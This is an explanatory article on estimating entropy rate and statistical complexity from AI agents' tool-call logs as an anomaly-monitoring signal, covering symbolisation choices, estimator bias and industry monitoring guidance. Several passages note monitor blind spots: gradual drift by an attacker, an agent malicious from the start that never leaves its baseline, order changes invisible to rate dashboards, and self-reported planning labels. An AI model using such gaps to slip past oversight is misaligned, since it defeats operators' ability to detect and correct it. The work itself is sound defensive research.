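# Entropy rate and statistical complexity as signals for monitoring deployed AI agents

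## Background: agents, action streams and entropy

Entropy rate and statistical complexity are two numbers that describe a sequence of symbols. The entropy rate measures how hard the next symbol is to predict given the whole past. Statistical complexity measures how much information about that past the best possible predictor must store. A third number, excess entropy, measures how much information the past provides about the future. All three come from information theory and the physics of chaotic systems, and are decades older than today's AI agents. An operator can estimate them for an agent that answers customers or repairs code by turning the agent's log into a sequence of symbols. It is much less settled whether the estimates help the operator notice that something has gone wrong.

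### Agents, harnesses and traces

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as running a search or editing a file, and reading their results. The model itself only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, supplies the prompts, offers the tools, executes whatever the model asks for and hands back the result. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, put the length of a task at tens to hundreds of such steps. The ordered record of one session is a trace. Here is a short invented one, from a coding agent with orders to fix a date bug:

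| Step | Action | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | "parse_date" | three files match |
| 2 | search | "timezone" | one file matches |
| 3 | edit | dates.py, line 41 | saved |
| 4 | test | whole suite | two tests fail |
| 5 | search | "leap_year" | one file matches |
| 6 | edit | dates.py, line 44 | saved |
| 7 | test | whole suite | all tests pass |

If we keep only the second column and write one letter per action, the session becomes SSETSET. An operator gets an action stream by joining thousands of these strings end to end.

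The table leaves out the text the model writes between actions. In most harnesses, each step begins with reasoning and ends with a tool call. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) tracks the model's uncertainty through both parts in 500 coding sessions and finds that it is high during the reasoning and drops sharply where the action begins. This uncertainty is about the next token (the word fragment that a language model emits), and computing it requires the model's own probabilities. Action entropy measures uncertainty about the next logged event, so findings about one may not apply to the other. The relationship between token entropy and the number of tool calls also differs between harnesses. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), average token entropy under the OpenClaw harness is highest in runs with a single call and lower in runs with more. Under the OpenCode harness, the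 runs that end in a wrong answer have their highest average at about four calls.

### Why watch the actions

Most operators already track whether tasks succeed, but an agent's actions contain information that success rates leave out. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 sessions and finds agents with nearly the same outcomes but reproducibly different workflows.

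The actions are also easy to collect. An operator who rents a model from another company has no access to its weights, and may not see its prompts or reasoning either. The anomaly detector *TraceAegis* (2025) therefore uses only tool calls, which a network gateway can collect without access to the agent's internals. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) makes the same case for entropies computed from traces.

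An alternative to counting actions is to have a second language model read and judge every session. This catches things that no count could, but it costs money on every session, and the second model makes mistakes of its own. Counting costs almost nothing. Cho and colleagues built a behavioural model from each of twelve public collections of traces in under a second on one processor core.

The operator gives up the content of each action, so step 3 in the table would be the same letter if the agent had edited the payroll file.

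### Current practice

Google Cloud already combines the two approaches. Its *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service, available to customers on request, that analyzes logs after the fact to avoid slowing the agent down. Fast statistical detectors filter the traffic first. A more compute-intensive reasoning step then analyzes the sessions they flag, and a final layer examines individual tool calls. The listed threats include infinite loops and oscillating retries, which a sequence statistic could in principle detect.

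AWS's guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends using two to four weeks of data to establish a baseline for each agent: how often it selects each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it needs, and how often it escalates to a human. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that many security teams struggle to set such baselines at all.

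No standard for monitoring agents exists yet. Two drafts are circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, though a draft there can be one person's proposal with no endorsement. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, defines a baseline as a statistical model of an agent's normal behaviour over a time window. The draft requires a short baseline, with a recommended length of 24 hours, and a long one of about 90 days, so that an attacker who shifts the agent's habits a little each day will leave a gap between the two. Each baseline includes event rates, the mix of event categories and the number of distinct tools in use. In the April version, Sharif acknowledges that no such scheme can detect an agent that is malicious from the start and never leaves its baseline, and proposes checks before deployment to cover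 this case. Wu (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, discusses agents that manage communication networks. Wu is concerned about "agent drift", a gradual decline in performance or reasoning, and knows of no control mechanism for it that works everywhere.

Nearly all of these baselines are rates and proportions. The order of actions is considered only when hand-written rules check for known attack patterns or a model reads the session. An agent that used its tools in the usual proportions but in a scrambled order would look normal on most of the dashboards this guidance describes. Sequence entropies are meant to detect such changes in order.

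### Entropy, with numbers

Suppose a coding agent follows this rule. After a search, it either searches again or edits, with equal chance. After an edit it always tests, and after a test it always searches. If a test ends a session, the search that follows is the first action of the next session. The trace in the table fits this rule. In the long run, half of all actions are searches, a quarter are edits and a quarter are tests.

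The Shannon entropy of a random quantity X, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has none. For the agent's actions the sum is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. People who work on agents call this the action entropy, and an operator can read it off a bar chart of tool use.

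Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x).

Let X be the current action and Y the next. After a search, two next actions are equally likely, so the entropy of Y is 1 bit. After an edit or a test, the next action is certain, so the entropy is 0. The average, weighted by how often each current action occurs, is the conditional entropy H(Y | X) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

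A second agent picks every action at random, choosing search with probability one half and edit and test with probability one quarter each, regardless of what it did before. It has the same bar chart and the same action entropy, 1.5 bits, as the first agent. But knowing its current action does not help predict the next, so its conditional entropy is also 1.5 bits, three times that of the first agent. The bar chart alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the first agent, which is repairing code, from the second, which is acting aimlessly.

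Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

It is 1 bit for the orderly agent and zero for the lottery. Knowing the previous action therefore removes two thirds of the orderly agent's entropy. Cho and colleagues found similar reductions, of 51 to 68%, in real traces.

The observer can also condition on more than one past action. Using a longer past never raises the uncertainty about the next action, and as the past grows, the uncertainty approaches a limit called the entropy rate. For the orderly agent, older actions add no information once the most recent one is known, so its entropy rate is 0.5 bits per symbol. Excess entropy is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future.

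These limits assume a stationary process, meaning a random sequence whose statistics do not depend on when observation starts. Real streams violate this condition, sometimes mildly and sometimes seriously. If the orderly agent's stream always opens with a search, the chance of a search over the first four steps is 1, ½, ¼ and ⅝, and it later settles near ½. After a few dozen symbols, the effect is too small to notice. An update to the agent in the middle of the log is more serious. Suppose an agent with two actions searches 90% of the time before the update and 10% of the time after it, choosing independently at each step. Each half of the log has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The whole log has equal numbers of both actions and an entropy of 1 bit, which describes neither version of the agent.

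Deployed agents change over time. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It advises rolling windows of a week for agents under active development and a month or more for stable ones. Stationarity is therefore an approximation that may hold within a window. Shortening the window improves the approximation but leaves fewer symbols to estimate from.

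*A Trace-Based, Memory-Constrained Theory of Agentic AI* (Koohestani, 2025) treats the agent and its environment as one closed loop that induces a probability distribution over traces. An entropy computed from a trace is therefore a property of the whole loop. It can change because users started asking harder questions, even if the model stayed the same.

### Where the three quantities come from

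Claude Shannon introduced entropy as a measure of information in 1948, in "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", and also defined the entropy per symbol of a message source. A decade later, Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai extended the idea to dynamical systems, which move from state to state by a fixed rule. They divided the space of possible states into cells, recorded which cell the system occupied at each time step, and computed the entropy rate of the resulting string. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the largest value that any finite division can reach. Turning an agent's log into a string of letters is much the same procedure, except that an operator has no theorem for choosing the best division.

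A fair coin has the highest entropy rate of any two-symbol process, so physicists in the 1980s wanted a separate measure of structure. James Crutchfield and Norman Packard used excess entropy early in that decade. In 1986 Peter Grassberger proposed measuring a sequence's complexity by the information one must store to forecast it optimally. Crutchfield and Karl Young called this statistical complexity in 1989 and related it to causal states, which are classes of pasts that give the same distribution over futures. A coin and a string of identical letters both have zero statistical complexity, because forecasting them optimally requires no information about the past. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) equivalently describes statistical complexity as the least information needed to reproduce the process. The field that developed from these ideas is called computational mechanics.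 In AXRP's podcast interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Riechers traces it to chaos theory and information theory, mostly within physics.

### What researchers have measured on agents

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) reports that an agent with increased randomness was more unpredictable than a structured agent on all seven datasets, but did not reproduce the structured agent's sensitivity to reasons or memory. (The paper's "causal state" is unrelated to Crutchfield and Young's.) This is broadly consistent with the theory that unpredictability and structure are separate properties and need separate measures.

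Others have fitted models to traces. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort raw actions and observations into categories, then learns Markov chains from them, in which the next step depends only on the current state. Its running example is penetration testing, the authorised attempt to break into computer systems. Cho and colleagues extract automata, which map states and the permitted moves between them, with between 7 and 43 states per dataset. Their method assigns one state to each type of action, plus a start state, whatever the data look like. The counts therefore reflect the size of the alphabet and don't measure complexity, since they don't show how much memory a good predictor would need.

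As of December 2026, no published study appears to plot statistical complexity against entropy rate for a deployed AI agent. The review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similarly named "causality-complexity plane" for classifying time series, but its horizontal axis is permutation entropy, which is calculated from the rank order of neighbouring values. Its measure of statistical complexity also differs from the one based on causal states.

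*Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (Garrone, 2025) is the closest related work, and it estimates entropy rate, statistical complexity and excess entropy together. Its agents are simulated caregivers, each paired with an elderly person, and no language model is involved. The agents' behaviour looked memoryless when Garrone pooled it into one series and divided it into coarse symbols. When he analysed each pair separately, he found some memory, most clearly in a measure of walkability encoded by the rank order of successive values.

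## Turning an agent's log into symbols

Symbolisation maps each logged event to one symbol of a finite alphabet, and every later estimate depends on that mapping. An AI agent, like Garrone's simulated caregivers, can look memoryless under one choice of symbols but not under another. The operator has to decide what counts as an event, how much of the event to include in the symbol, and how to handle parallel calls, waiting times and the boundaries between sessions.

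The effects of these choices are easy to calculate for a toy agent that reads (R), edits (E) or tests (T). After an edit, it always tests. After a read or a test, it reads or edits with equal probability. Unlike the earlier coding agent, it can therefore edit again immediately after a test. A typical stretch of its log is RRETETRETRRRET, and in the long run each action makes up a third of the stream.

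### What counts as an event

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describe an agent's work as a set of spans, each of which records one operation with its start and end times. A request to the model is one kind of span, and the execution of a tool is another. The two typically alternate because the harness calls the model again after each tool result.

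If an operator writes one symbol per span, with C for each request to the model, the toy agent's stream begins CRCRCECT. Every C is perfectly predictable, so the entropy rate per symbol falls by half, although the agent's actions are as unpredictable as before.

Including returned results among the symbols has a large effect on published figures. Cho and colleagues give a symbol to every message in a trace, including the messages that return results to the model. In their data from SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, these results have the role "user". User messages make up 49.9% of the symbols and never occur twice in a row, so the string alternates between user messages and agent actions. The previous symbol therefore shows whose turn it is, which alone removes 1 bit of uncertainty. Conditioning on the previous symbol lowered the measured entropy by 1.10 bits, from 2.16 to 1.06,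 so turn-taking accounts for nearly all of the 51% reduction on this dataset.

Conditioning on the two previous symbols takes in the agent's own last action and lowers the entropy further, to 0.80 bits. Counted per agent action instead of per message, the last two figures double to about 2.1 and 1.6 bits. The previous action therefore removes roughly a quarter of the uncertainty about the next one. This shows some structure in the agent's sequence of actions, but much less than the overall drop in entropy suggests.

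Logs also miss events and duplicate them. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add logging by hand for tools that automatic logging does not cover. If they don't, calls to those tools are missing from the log. A call to a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services, can be logged twice because MCP has its own logging.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing logging libraries keep using the older version until someone opts in to the newer one. Opting in could rename part of the alphabet without any change in the agent.

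### Tool names alone

By default, the OpenTelemetry format includes the name of each tool but leaves out its arguments and results, which may contain sensitive information. The simplest coding therefore uses one symbol per tool name.

One tool can do several jobs, though. Coding agents often have a general command-line tool: in SWE-smith, another of Cho and colleagues' coding datasets, the log contains "bash" alongside a dedicated editor. If the toy agent uses the command line both to read files and to run tests, its reads and tests become the same symbol. If it has a dedicated reading tool but edits and tests from the command line, its edits and tests become the same symbol. Here is the earlier stretch of log under each coding:

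| Coding | Stream |
|---|---|
| Read, edit and test separate | R R E T E T R E T R R R E T |
| Read and test merged into O | O O E O E O O E O O O O E O |
| Edit and test merged into W | R R W W W W R W W R R R W W |

The stream of O's and E's never contains two edits in a row. Mathematicians call it the golden mean process, because each added symbol multiplies the number of permitted strings by a factor that approaches the golden mean, about 1.618. The most recent symbol is still enough to predict the next one as well as possible, since an E is always followed by an O, and after an O both symbols are equally likely.

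The stream of R's and W's is the even process, in which the W's between two R's always come in runs of even length. Predicting the symbol after a W requires knowing whether the run so far is odd or even. After an odd number of W's, the next symbol must be W. After an even number, R and W are equally likely. Runs can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of past symbols is always enough to tell which case applies. Merging two labels has turned a process with one-step memory into one with unlimited memory, even though a predictor needs to store only whether the current run is odd or even.

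Merging symbols cannot raise the entropy rate. A string of L merged symbols is a function of the original string, so its block entropy H(L), the Shannon entropy of strings of length L, cannot exceed the original's. Dividing by L and letting L grow gives the same inequality for the entropy rates. In these two codings the rates are equal because an observer can undo the merging. An O directly after an E must be a test, and any other O must be a read. Merging all three actions into one symbol would permanently destroy the information and reduce the entropy rate to zero.

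The inequality holds only in the limit of a long past. If an operator conditions on only the previous symbol, merging edit with test raises the toy agent's conditional entropy from 0.67 to 0.87 bits. The agent looks more random only because the merge has moved useful information further back than the operator looks.

### Adding arguments and results

Including tool results in the symbols can show where an agent's apparent randomness comes from. Suppose half of the toy agent's tests fail, and that it always edits after a failure and reads after a success. In a log of tool names alone, the agent appears to edit or read with equal probability after every test. If the operator splits the test symbol into "pass" and "fail", the agent's next step becomes certain, and the randomness moves to the test result. The entropy rate is the same under both codings, but the finer one lets the operator see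 that the agent is responding sensibly to its tests.

OpenTelemetry requires an error type whenever an operation ends in an error, such as a timeout, so an operator can at least mark failed calls without storing any content. Arguments are harder to encode because file names and search queries can take unlimited values, so the operator must group them to keep the alphabet finite.

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, groups whole tool calls into four letters: X for explore, E for execute, P for plan and V for verify. The coding, called XEPV, comes from 347 sessions of DunCrew, an agent system that runs on a user's own computer. Its classifier considers arguments and recent history as well as tool names:

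- A call becomes V if it reads something the agent recently wrote, retries a tool immediately after an error, or runs a compiler, test or style check after a write.
- A call becomes X if it searches the web or reads something the agent has not yet seen.
- The model itself assigns P when it reasons or makes a plan.
- Everything else becomes E.

In the DunCrew data, 46.6% of letters are X, 37.5% are E, 12.6% are P and 3.3% are V.

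The coding adds memory of its own, because the same read can be coded as X or V depending on earlier writes. Even an agent that picked its tools and files at random would produce hardly any V's before its first write. A memory estimate from the coded string therefore reflects both the agent and the classifier. A separate problem is that the monitored model controls when the letter P appears. Deng says that P cannot be reliably inferred from tool calls, so the operator has no independent check on it.

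Comparisons between systems are also difficult. Deng wrote a separate set of rules to apply XEPV to 2,000 SWE-agent sessions, and P never occurs there because that harness requires a command in every turn. The rules also count submitting the finished work as verification, so an agent that edits a file and submits it untested produces an E followed by a V. In DunCrew, 2.1% of E's are followed directly by a V. The share in SWE-agent is several times higher, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the agents' behaviour and how much from the submission rule.

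An operator can also learn the alphabet from the data. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) used byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. Oderinwale compared ten coding agents and settled on a vocabulary of 192 entries. For the toy agent, the first pair to merge is ET. Each symbol in the new stream is then R or [ET] with equal probability, regardless of the symbols before it. The merge therefore removes the original one-step memory, whereas giving edits and tests the same label made the memory unlimited.

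Learned symbols cover different numbers of actions, so entropies per symbol are not directly comparable between agents. Oderinwale reports an entropy of 5.56 bits for Claude 3.5 under the SWE-agent harness and 0.00 bits for the same model under Agentless, a harness with a fixed procedure. The Agentless sessions average 13 steps and compress to one thirteenth of their length, so each session became a single symbol.

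### How fine an alphabet

A finer alphabet preserves more distinctions but needs more data. Even Deng's four-letter alphabet allows 256 strings of length four, and Deng estimates that one user doing ten tasks a day would need about a year of logs to study them reliably. The largest alphabet in Cho and colleagues' collection has 42 symbols, which allow 74,088 strings of length three.

Cho and colleagues also tested how much the choice of coding matters for predicting whether a run will fail. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random failed run above a random successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. They tried four levels of detail, but three gave the same results on both datasets they tabulated, so the test effectively compares two codings. The coarse one records only who sent each message, and the finer one adds the type of message or the tool.

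| Dataset | Symbols | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 4 | 0.688 |
| SWE-smith | 9 | 0.692 |
| SWE-agent | 2 | 0.663 |
| SWE-agent | 18 | 0.659 |

The entropy-based predictor in this table probably measures mostly how long each run lasted, in which case the alphabet would hardly matter. Cho and colleagues instead conclude that the signal is stable across reasonable alphabets. But the SWE-agent string has only two symbols, which alternate as the turns do, so almost nothing except its length can differ between runs. In a separate test on the same data, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.659. Cho and colleagues also found that entropy and trace length are strongly correlated.

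The alphabet mattered more in a fuller comparison on twelve datasets, where the finer coding matched or beat the coarse one on ten. The two codings differed by 0.05 or more on only four datasets, where the coarse alphabet had shrunk to three symbols or fewer. The finer coding gained between 0.05 and 0.20 on these four, three of which were customer-service tasks and one mobile phone navigation.

A coding can also completely hide the differences between two agents. Arigbabu built two versions of an agent that plans study courses, one with the LangChain framework and an OpenAI model and the other with Google's Agent Development Kit and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both versions completed the same three tasks, and both had an action entropy of 2.322 bits.

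That number is log₂ 5, the entropy of five equally frequent symbols. Both versions used the same log schema and planning helpers, and every run consisted of the same five steps, from assessing the learner to writing the response, so the entropy is the same whatever the model does inside each step. An operator who replaced one model with the other would see no change in this reading. Arigbabu says the result is not evidence of identical behaviour.

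### Parallel calls

Many models can request several tools in one reply, and the harness may run them at the same time. The logged events then overlap, but a string of symbols must list them in some order. OpenTelemetry recommends an identifier for each call, which distinguishes the calls but doesn't give their order.

Sorting parallel tool calls by finishing time is the easiest option and probably the worst. If a file read and a web search finish in random order, each such pair adds 1 bit of entropy from the network. Three different tools can add as much as log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Alphabetical order removes this noise, but it makes a parallel read and search look the same as a read followed by a search, where the agent saw the file before searching. The operator could instead give each combination of tools its own symbol. Ten tools allow 1,023 combinations, so this works only if the agent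 uses few of them.

A sensible default is to record parallel calls in the order the model's reply lists them, because any randomness in that order comes from the model. Adding a symbol for the start of each reply would distinguish parallel calls from successive ones. It would also lower the entropy per symbol, as the C's did in the toy agent's stream.

### Time between events

All of these codings ignore time. A test that takes a second and a test that takes an hour produce the same symbol.

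An operator could instead record one symbol per second for whatever the agent is doing. Suppose the toy agent's reads and edits take one second each and its tests take sixty. About 97% of the symbols are then T, and the entropy rate is 0.03 bits per second. If the test server slows to half its speed, the entropy rate falls by almost half, even though the agent's decisions haven't changed.

Another approach treats the waiting time between events as part of the data. In *Structure and Randomness of Continuous-time, Discrete-event Processes*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) calculated the entropy rate and statistical complexity for a broad class of event streams in continuous time. The simplest is a renewal process, in which the waits are independent draws from one distribution. More generally, the distribution of the wait depends on a hidden state, much as an agent might pause longer after a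 failed test than after a read.

Predicting events takes more memory when their timing matters. If the toy agent's tests usually take a minute, predicting the next event requires knowing how long the current test has been running. The elapsed time is useless only if waits are memoryless, as in radioactive decay. *Informational and Causal Architecture of Continuous-time Renewal and Hidden Semi-Markov Processes* (2016) relates the statistical complexity of such a stream to the complexity of the underlying symbol sequence and to the complexity of the waiting times, averaged over states and symbols. The waiting-time component is the entropy of a continuous quantity, so it depends on the unit of time. Switching from seconds to milliseconds adds log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, so readings are comparable only if they use the same unit.

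The wait between events in an agent's log includes the model's computing time, delays at the company hosting the model and, in customer service, the user's reply time. It makes sense to leave time out of the main symbol stream and monitor it separately, unless the operator wants to detect changes in pace.

### Joining the sessions

Agent sessions are short, but estimating entropy rate requires long strings. The usual remedy is to join the sessions into one string, with a special symbol such as $ after each.

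Without the marker, joining sessions creates pairs of actions the agent never chose. If a time limit stops the toy agent just after an edit and the next session opens with a read, the stream contains the pair ER, which the agent's rule forbids. These false pairs matter most when sessions are short. The web-browsing traces in Cho and colleagues' collection have a median of five steps, so joins could account for a substantial share of the pairs.

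The marker works exactly if the sessions are independent draws from a single distribution and have a finite average length. The behaviour within a session may change from beginning to end. The joined stream is nevertheless stationary for an observer who starts to look at a random point, because every $ returns the process to the same starting condition. Its entropy rate is

h = H(S) / N,

where H(S) is the entropy of a whole session, treated as one random string, and N is the average number of symbols per session, including the marker. For example, if an agent's sessions are R$ or ET$ with equal chance, H(S) is 1 bit, N is 2.5 and h is 0.4 bits per symbol.

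Arigbabu calculates H(S) and calls it trajectory entropy. It is zero for the course-planning agent, because every run has the same five steps in the same order. The joined stream would therefore have an entropy rate of zero, although its action entropy is 2.322 bits. In Arigbabu's synthetic test data, an agent that plans before acting has a higher action entropy (2.80 bits) than a simple search agent (1.78 bits). But the planning agent has a lower entropy rate, calculated as trajectory entropy divided by session length, at about 0.31 bits per symbol compared with about 0.36 for the search agent.

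Real sessions are not independent, because users retry failed tasks and some agents carry memories over to later sessions. This may be a mild problem. Cho and colleagues found that they needed about 11% more traces on average to build their automata when the traces were dependent. A change in the mix of tasks is more serious, because the sessions no longer come from a single distribution. If office workers use an agent by day and automated jobs use it by night, the daytime and night-time streams can each be stationary while the combined stream is not.

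Sorting all events by clock time mixes events from unrelated tasks when sessions run at the same time. OpenTelemetry provides a conversation identifier for grouping events into sessions, but it requires logging software to include the identifier only when it is available.

Joining sessions into one stream also gives long sessions more weight. Cho and colleagues found that 44% of the failed SWE-agent runs they examined were stuck in loops. These runs averaged 99 steps, while the other failed runs averaged 29, so the stuck runs supply nearly three quarters of the symbols from failed runs. A few more stuck runs can noticeably change the entropy rate even if most sessions are unchanged.

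The marker should not depend on how the session ended. In the mobile-phone dataset, the last symbol is either COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, so predicting failure from the full trace gives a meaningless AUROC of 1.000. If an agent runs continuously, its log has no natural place for a marker. The operator can cut the log at long pauses or at midnight, but such a cut does not return the agent to a common starting condition, so the formula for joined sessions no longer applies.

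## Estimating the entropy rate

The entropy rate depends on an infinitely long past, but every log is finite. An operator can estimate it by counting short blocks of symbols or by fitting a model that predicts the next symbol. On logs as short as a single agent session, the error from either method can be larger than the changes the operator wants to detect.

### From block entropy to entropy rate

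Written out, the block entropy is

H(L) = −Σ p(s₁…s_L) log₂ p(s₁…s_L),

where the sum runs over all possible strings of L consecutive symbols and H(0) is zero. The apparent entropy rate is the growth in block entropy when the block gets one symbol longer:

h(L) = H(L) − H(L−1).

The quantity h(L) is the uncertainty about the next symbol for an observer who knows the L−1 symbols before it. The entropy rate h is the limit of h(L) as the block length L increases.

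For a stationary process, h(L) can never rise as L grows. Write S₁, S₂ and so on for successive symbols. Then

h(L+1) = H(S_{L+1} | S₁…S_L) ≤ H(S_{L+1} | S₂…S_L) = H(S_L | S₁…S_{L−1}) = h(L).

The inequality holds because removing S₁ from the conditioning cannot make the next symbol easier to predict. The equality after it follows from stationarity, since shifting the whole window by one step leaves the statistics the same. Because h(L) never increases with L and is never negative, it converges to a limit.

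For the toy agent that reads, edits and tests, the next action carries 1 bit of uncertainty after a read or a test and none after an edit. So h = ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol. Here is h(L) for the three codings of its log:

| L | All separate | Read and test merged (golden mean) | Edit and test merged (even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.585 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
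| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.730 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.719 |

The golden mean coding reaches the entropy rate at L = 2, but the even coding is still above it at L = 6. In the even coding, an observer who has seen only a single W doesn't know whether the agent has just edited or just tested, and sees an R next one time in four. The uncertainty is then 0.811 bits, so h(2) = ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.811 = 0.874. A longer block helps only if it reaches back to the last R. Every two extra symbols halve the remaining excess, which is about 0.013 bits at L = 10. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, found the same exponential approach when they fitted a curve to the even process.

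Structure that extends beyond the observer's blocks looks like randomness. One of their examples is a 16-symbol pattern of zeros and ones that repeats forever. Its entropy rate is zero, but an observer who counts single symbols estimates 0.90 bits per symbol. Blocks must be 12 symbols long to distinguish every position in the pattern. In the same way, an agent stuck in a long loop could look almost as random as a series of coin flips.

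Stopping when h(L) stops falling is also risky. In another of Crutchfield and Feldman's examples, the first two symbols of every three are fair coin flips, and the third is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they agree. h(1) and h(2) are both 1 bit, so an observer who stopped there would conclude that the process was a fair coin, even though its entropy rate is 0.667 bits.

### Counting blocks

The plug-in estimator replaces the true probabilities in these formulas with observed frequencies. The toy agent's 14-symbol stretch, RRETETRETRRRET, contains 13 overlapping pairs: ET four times, RR and RE three times each, TR twice and TE once. The entropy of the pairs is 2.200 bits and that of the single symbols is 1.557 bits. The estimate of h(2) is the difference, 0.643 bits, which is close to the true 0.667.

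The true h(L) is 0.667 for every L from 2 upwards, but the estimates for L = 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 0.656, 0.422, 0.044 and −0.152. By length five, all ten blocks in the stretch are different, so the estimated block entropy is log₂ 10, which depends only on the number of blocks. At length six there are only nine blocks, and the estimated block entropy drops to log₂ 9. The estimate of h(6) is the second value minus the first, so it is negative, which a true entropy rate cannot be.

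Part of this failure is a general downward bias. Suppose someone flips a fair coin twice and estimates its entropy from the observed frequencies. The estimate is 0 bits if the flips agree and 1 bit if they differ. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. Random variation makes observed frequencies more uneven than the true ones on average, which lowers the estimate.

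Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock (2008), in *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series*, point out that the plug-in estimator has two errors with opposite signs. For any fixed block length, limited data make the estimate of block entropy too low on average. But short blocks miss structure, which makes the estimated entropy rate too high. The two errors can cancel, so an operator can't conclude from a plausible estimate that the block length is right.

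Short sessions also limit how high the estimate can go. The entropy of N observed blocks cannot exceed log₂ N, which it reaches when all the blocks differ. A 50-step session therefore cannot yield a block entropy above log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, at any block length. The toy agent's true block entropy exceeds this limit at L = 7. An agent that chose at random among ten tools would exceed it at L = 2, where the true value is 6.6 bits. Its estimated entropy rate would typically be 2.4 bits or less instead of 3.3, wrongly suggesting a pattern in its choices.

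The Miller–Madow correction, which dates from the 1950s, compensates for some of the bias. It adds

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

bits to a plug-in entropy, where K is the number of different blocks that occur and N is the number of blocks counted. To correct h(L), an operator corrects H(L) and H(L−1) and then subtracts. The toy agent has five possible pairs and three possible symbols, so the net correction is about 1.44/N bits. With 1,000 symbols this is roughly 0.001 bits, well below the random error of about 0.009 bits.

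The correction assumes that nearly all the possible blocks have already occurred. In a short log most have not, so the correction fails where the operator most needs it. For the agent with ten tools, the estimate of H(2) from a 50-step session is too low by at least 1.0 bits, and the correction can add back at most 0.7 bits. It also treats blocks as independent samples, although overlapping blocks share most of their symbols.

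### How much data the alphabet requires

A Markov chain with S symbols has about S² transition probabilities, so the amount of data needed grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (Han, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) proves that the plug-in estimator needs a log much longer than S² symbols to be reliable across all such chains. This is true even if the symbols are independent, because the estimator doesn't assume independence and still has to estimate every transition probability.

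They show that for n transitions between S independent and equally likely symbols, the estimate is too low by at least ln(S²/(n + S − 1)) nats on average (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 500 transitions and the 42 symbols of Cho and colleagues' largest alphabet, the estimate would average at least 1.7 bits below the true value of 5.4 bits.

Han and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average bias that holds for every stationary Markov chain. For 42 symbols and about 176,000 observed transitions, the limit is 0.14 bits. Estimating a real agent's entropy rate usually takes much less data than this worst case implies, because most pairs of symbols never occur. The SWE-agent traces have 24 symbols and therefore 576 possible pairs, but Cho and colleagues count only 51 transitions in their automaton.

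A better estimator reduces the data requirement from S² to about S²/ln S. For each symbol, it collects the symbols that directly follow it and estimates the entropy of that collection with a method designed for large alphabets. It then averages these estimates, weighted by how often each symbol occurs. Han and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better over a wide range of conditions. For 42 symbols, ln S is 3.7, so the estimator reduces the requirement by a factor of about 3.7, but a single session still doesn't provide enough data.

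The guarantee covers only reversible chains, which have the same statistics when read backwards. The toy agent's chain is not reversible, since ET is twice as common as TE. The influence of the chain's starting point must also fade reasonably fast. If it doesn't, the bias of the plug-in estimate still vanishes with enough data, but its random error can stay large. For example, an agent might spend weeks on one kind of task before switching to another. A month of its log may contain hundreds of thousands of symbols but only one or two switches, too few to estimate the long-run mix of tasks well.

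### Match lengths

Lempel–Ziv estimators don't require a block length. They come from data compression and rely on the fact that predictable sequences repeat themselves. At each position, the estimator finds the longest string starting there that also starts somewhere in the preceding n symbols, and adds one to its length. If the process is stationary and ergodic (its long-run averages converge to their expected values), this length divided by log₂ n approaches 1/h as n grows.

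In the toy agent's stretch, the string RETRRRET starts at the seventh symbol. RET also occurs starting at the second symbol, but RETR doesn't occur earlier, so the match length is 4. With six symbols of history, the estimate is log₂ 6 / 4 = 0.65 bits. At the tenth symbol, the same calculation gives 1.06 bits. The method averages over many positions because estimates from single positions are this noisy.

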